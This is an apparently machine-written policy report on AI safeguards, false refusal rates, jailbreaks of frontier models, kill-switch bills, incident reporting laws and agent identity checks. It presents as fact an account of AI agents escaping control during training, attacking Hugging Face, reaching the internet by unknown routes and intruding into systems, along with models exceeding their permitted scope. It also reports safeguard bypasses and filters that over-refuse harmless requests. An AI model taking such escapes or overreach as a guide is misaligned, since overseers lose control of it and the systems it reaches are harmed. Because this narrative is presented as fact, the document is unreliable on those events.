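OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber are the closest thing to a measured false refusal rate. NewsBricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* (2026) reports that the model completed 100% of general safety and software-repair requests, 97% of authorised requests to test a system by attacking it, and 96% of requests to build an exploit. Some of the remaining 3–4% may have failed for reasons other than refusal. Even so, if a job needs 20 exploit-building requests and each has an independent 96% chance of success, only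 44% of such jobs would finish without an interruption.

These figures are for a tool used by vetted specialists, so they don't measure how often ordinary users are wrongly refused. Anthropic says an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards substantially reduced false positives, but the product page gives no rate, so a laboratory can't tell whether the safeguards will wrongly block one request in a thousand or one in ten.

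OpenAI argues that no system could prevent all misuse in cyber security without severely harming defensive work, because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. In its cyber security plan, the company rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest tools to a few organisations. Some security researchers think it still restricts too much. They say limits in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

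The limits mainly affect people who follow the rules, as critics say, but the restricted models have already helped defenders. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes.

### What have outsiders checked?

Most of the evidence that the new safeguards work comes from the companies that built them, and most independent evidence is about failures. The UK AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own tests, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

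NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's research systems in October, the day before OpenAI described its offline training. The findings show that outside testing is useful, but not how many vulnerabilities remain. METR's August investigation doesn't show that either, because it covered the agents' behaviour in July, not the defences OpenAI built afterwards.

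OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber are encouraging but unverified. Without safety instructions, the model went outside its permitted scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce about 70 violations. OpenAI reports no violations when it added the instructions, but even if it had tried 1,000 runs without one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. The model's training also included a simulation of the July attack, so it may do better on tests that resemble that attack than on a new kind of problem.

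## What can governments and internet services do?

Governments can order a company to withdraw a model, and in June 2026 the United States did so for 18 days. They can also make developers report incidents, but the state laws that require this focus on deaths, injuries and very large losses, and would probably not cover most of the known break-ins by agents. Cloud companies, banks and websites can check who is behind an agent. These checks can help even after a developer has lost control of the agent, although criminals can get past many of them.

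### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before making either model available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

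The order was aimed at misuse. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that the department gave:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
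- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to doubt. The department had never used them to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review argues that the order doesn't fit the legal definition of an export, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

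On 26 June the department let some US organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, but kept the limits on Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

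The order may have done little to limit what attackers can do. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order followed from the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

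Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government steps in. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability.

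The government also got results with a request instead of an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. A request is quicker to change than an order, but a company can refuse it.

### Bills that would create a shutdown power

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Companies would have to keep the technical means to stop their systems and report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department would have to issue its rules within 90 days of the bill becoming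 law. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee on 26 November.

The bill mainly addresses loss of control but might not cover the attack that prompted it. It applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, that their developer offers to others, and that earned the developer at least $500 million in the previous year. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which is when the attack began.

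Even if those gaps were closed, a government order would usually come too late to stop an attack like July's, which lasted about three days. The power would be more useful afterwards, if a developer knew a model was dangerous but hesitated to withdraw it because customers depended on it.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would similarly let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That wording could cover models still in training. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

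Senator John Kennedy proposed leaving the kill switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked his bill in September. Stan reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 18 September telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and check regularly that it works. Regular checks are sensible, since the automatic stop on OpenAI's training run failed two days later.

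Any bill that doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. These majorities make hearings and votes more likely, but they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

### What developers have to report

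California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Four kinds of incident count:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
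- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

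New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it is close to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have replaced all three state laws with federal rules. Trahan's new version of the bill would override only the weaker state laws.

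The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. That duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which gives them five days to report a serious cyber security breach.

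The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. It is a voluntary agreement between Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord covers both misuse and loss of control. The companies promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Hindustan Times, 2026, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

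### Would a break-in at Medicare have to be reported?

The incidents OpenAI disclosed in October involved medical and government data. In a similar intrusion, an agent in a training run could get into a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and read patients' records. Nobody would be injured, and the damage would be far below $1 billion.

| Rule | Who must be told, and how soon | Does it cover this intrusion? |
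|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Probably not, unless the agent deceived its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state, 72 hours | Not before 2027, and probably not then |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, without undue delay | Doubtful, because the harm is outside the EU and the model may be unreleased |
| White House accord | The company's own board committee, no deadline | Yes, but only inside the company |
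| AI Kill Switch Act (not law) | Department of Homeland Security, 15 days | Not if the model is unreleased |
| US health privacy law | Affected patients, 60 days | Yes, once Medicare discovers it |

Medicare therefore has the clearest duty, but it may not know that anything happened. The developer has the records that would reveal the intrusion, but the state laws, which define incidents mainly by the damage done, probably don't require it to share them. An agent that breaks into a health portal without doing harm could be as important a warning as one that does harm, because the next agent may do the same with more access.

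The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers an incident, so even a 72-hour limit achieves little if the developer doesn't search its records. OpenAI didn't discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months after they happened. Audits could help, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who checks it and how.

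Federal reporting rules may still change. Trahan's rewrite would widen incident reporting. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to examine how AI-related breaches are reported, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its report is due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced the task force.

### Checks on who rents computers

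An escaped agent needs computers to run on, and so does a criminal who uses an open-weight model. A cloud company could ask customers to prove who they are, investigate unusual use, and close accounts. These measures would address both misuse and loss of control, because they apply whether a person or an agent is behind a false identity.

The main new US rule, which the Commerce Department introduced in November 2026, is instead meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they can't buy. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes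 License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The US export rule for advanced AI chips requires suppliers to ask whether a data centre's customers belong to companies in restricted countries. If the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

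The BIS rule on remote access to US AI chips abroad would do little about escaped agents. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A full-size copy of GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, needs at least 16 of those chips, so 750 could run about 46 copies, each serving many agents at once. An agent that rented chips through a front company in an unrestricted country would not trigger the rule at all.

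The legal basis is again uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to say its export rules did not cover providing computing power.

### How an agent identifier works

An agent identifier tells a website who is responsible for an agent. The version closest to everyday use is signed web traffic, which relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys:

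1. The operator creates the pair, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a known web address.
2. Each time the agent requests a page, the operator's software uses the private key to add a signature. The signature covers details such as the site's name and the time, so nobody can reuse it later or elsewhere.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key could have produced it.
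4. The website decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down or refuse it, and keeps a record in case it needs to complain.

OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. A fuller identifier could also name the model, list what the operator has authorised the agent to do and give a contact who can stop it. If the shop owner's agent ordered 5,000 catalogues, the printer could check whether the agent was authorised to spend that much.

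Identifiers would have helped in some of the known cases. Epoch AI couldn't confirm which company's model had attacked its website in October, and a signature would have identified the company. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. But those agents reached the internet by a route OpenAI didn't know about, and a signature helps only if the operator adds it at a point that all the agent's traffic must pass through.

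A signature also doesn't show that an agent is safe, because the signer could be a careless operator or a thief who has copied the private key.

Signing an agent's requests with an identifier is voluntary, so identifiers constrain honest operators first. A fraudster can leave the signature off, and the agent will look like any other visitor. A website can't simply block unsigned requests, because that would also shut out people, whose browsers don't sign their requests.

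Signatures from honest operators can still make it easier to block malicious agents. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website each day, 900 of them harmless and 100 malicious. If none sign, blocking everything that looks automated shuts out nine harmless agents for every malicious one. If all 900 harmless agents sign, the website can admit them and be much more aggressive in blocking anything else that looks automated. It still needs to tell unsigned agents from people, which gets harder as agents get better at using a browser.

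Two members of Congress announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on tracking agents and verifying who built them. The sponsors had not formally introduced the bill by mid-September, and guidance would still leave signing optional.

### Proof of personhood and platform rules

Proof-of-personhood schemes let people show that they are human. An issuer checks someone once, for example by passport or iris scan, and puts a credential on their phone. When a website requires proof, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The website can then limit each person to one account. World, a project that Sam Altman helped found, uses iris scans.

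These schemes limit how many accounts one operator can open, but they can't show who is using an account. A person can hand a verified account to an agent or sell it to a fraudster. If a credential rents for $20, a fraudster who wants 1,000 accounts has to spend $20,000. That would make a scam unprofitable if it earns $5 per account, but not if it earns $500. The schemes also don't help when the platform's operator is dishonest, as with the studio that filled its own dating apps with invented people.

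Identity checks tied to payment are a better way to catch an agent that has no human sponsor. US banks must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, and Upwork asks freelancers to verify their identity. These rules were written for human fraudsters, but they also affect whether escaped agents could pay for their own computing. In the earlier example of a better agent, the population of agents multiplies by 1.6 each month when it loses 20% of its income to closed accounts and frozen payments. If it lost 50%, it would stop growing.

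The main weakness of identity checks is that people can use borrowed identities. North Korean operatives have passed such checks to get remote jobs under false pretences, and an AI agent could pay someone to pass them on its behalf. Repeating the check when money leaves an account would catch some cases that a single check at registration misses.

### Privacy, open models, foreign providers and cost

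Identity checks can expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and whistleblowers. Someone whose iris scan leaks can't easily replace it, as they could a password. Supporters reply that a well-designed credential doesn't let websites link a person's accounts, and that services could ask for it only before risky actions such as moving money or posting in bulk. Both protections depend on who runs the scheme. A government such as Mali's, which monitors 25 million SIM cards, could insist on a less private design.

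Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, a government can't recall it by giving its developer an order. The June order against Anthropic, for example, had no effect on Kimi K2.7. Controls on cloud accounts and payments work better because they apply no matter which model an agent uses. They have less effect on small models that run on a criminal's own computer or on hijacked household devices.

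**Foreign providers.** Strict checks in one country may send customers who plan misuse to providers in another. The US can influence foreign data centres because their operators want American chips, and the November rule relies on this. That influence will weaken if other countries produce good enough chips of their own. A provider that has all the chips it needs also has less reason to cooperate.

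If a full identity check costs $5, the expense is trivial on a $10,000 computing order, but it takes half the first month's revenue from a customer who pays $10. Checking only large or unusual orders would avoid most of this expense, though an agent could split its order among many small accounts. The thresholds in the shutdown bills involve a similar compromise. For example, the $500 million revenue test in the AI Kill Switch Act spares small companies but also exempts a dangerous model that has not yet earned any money.
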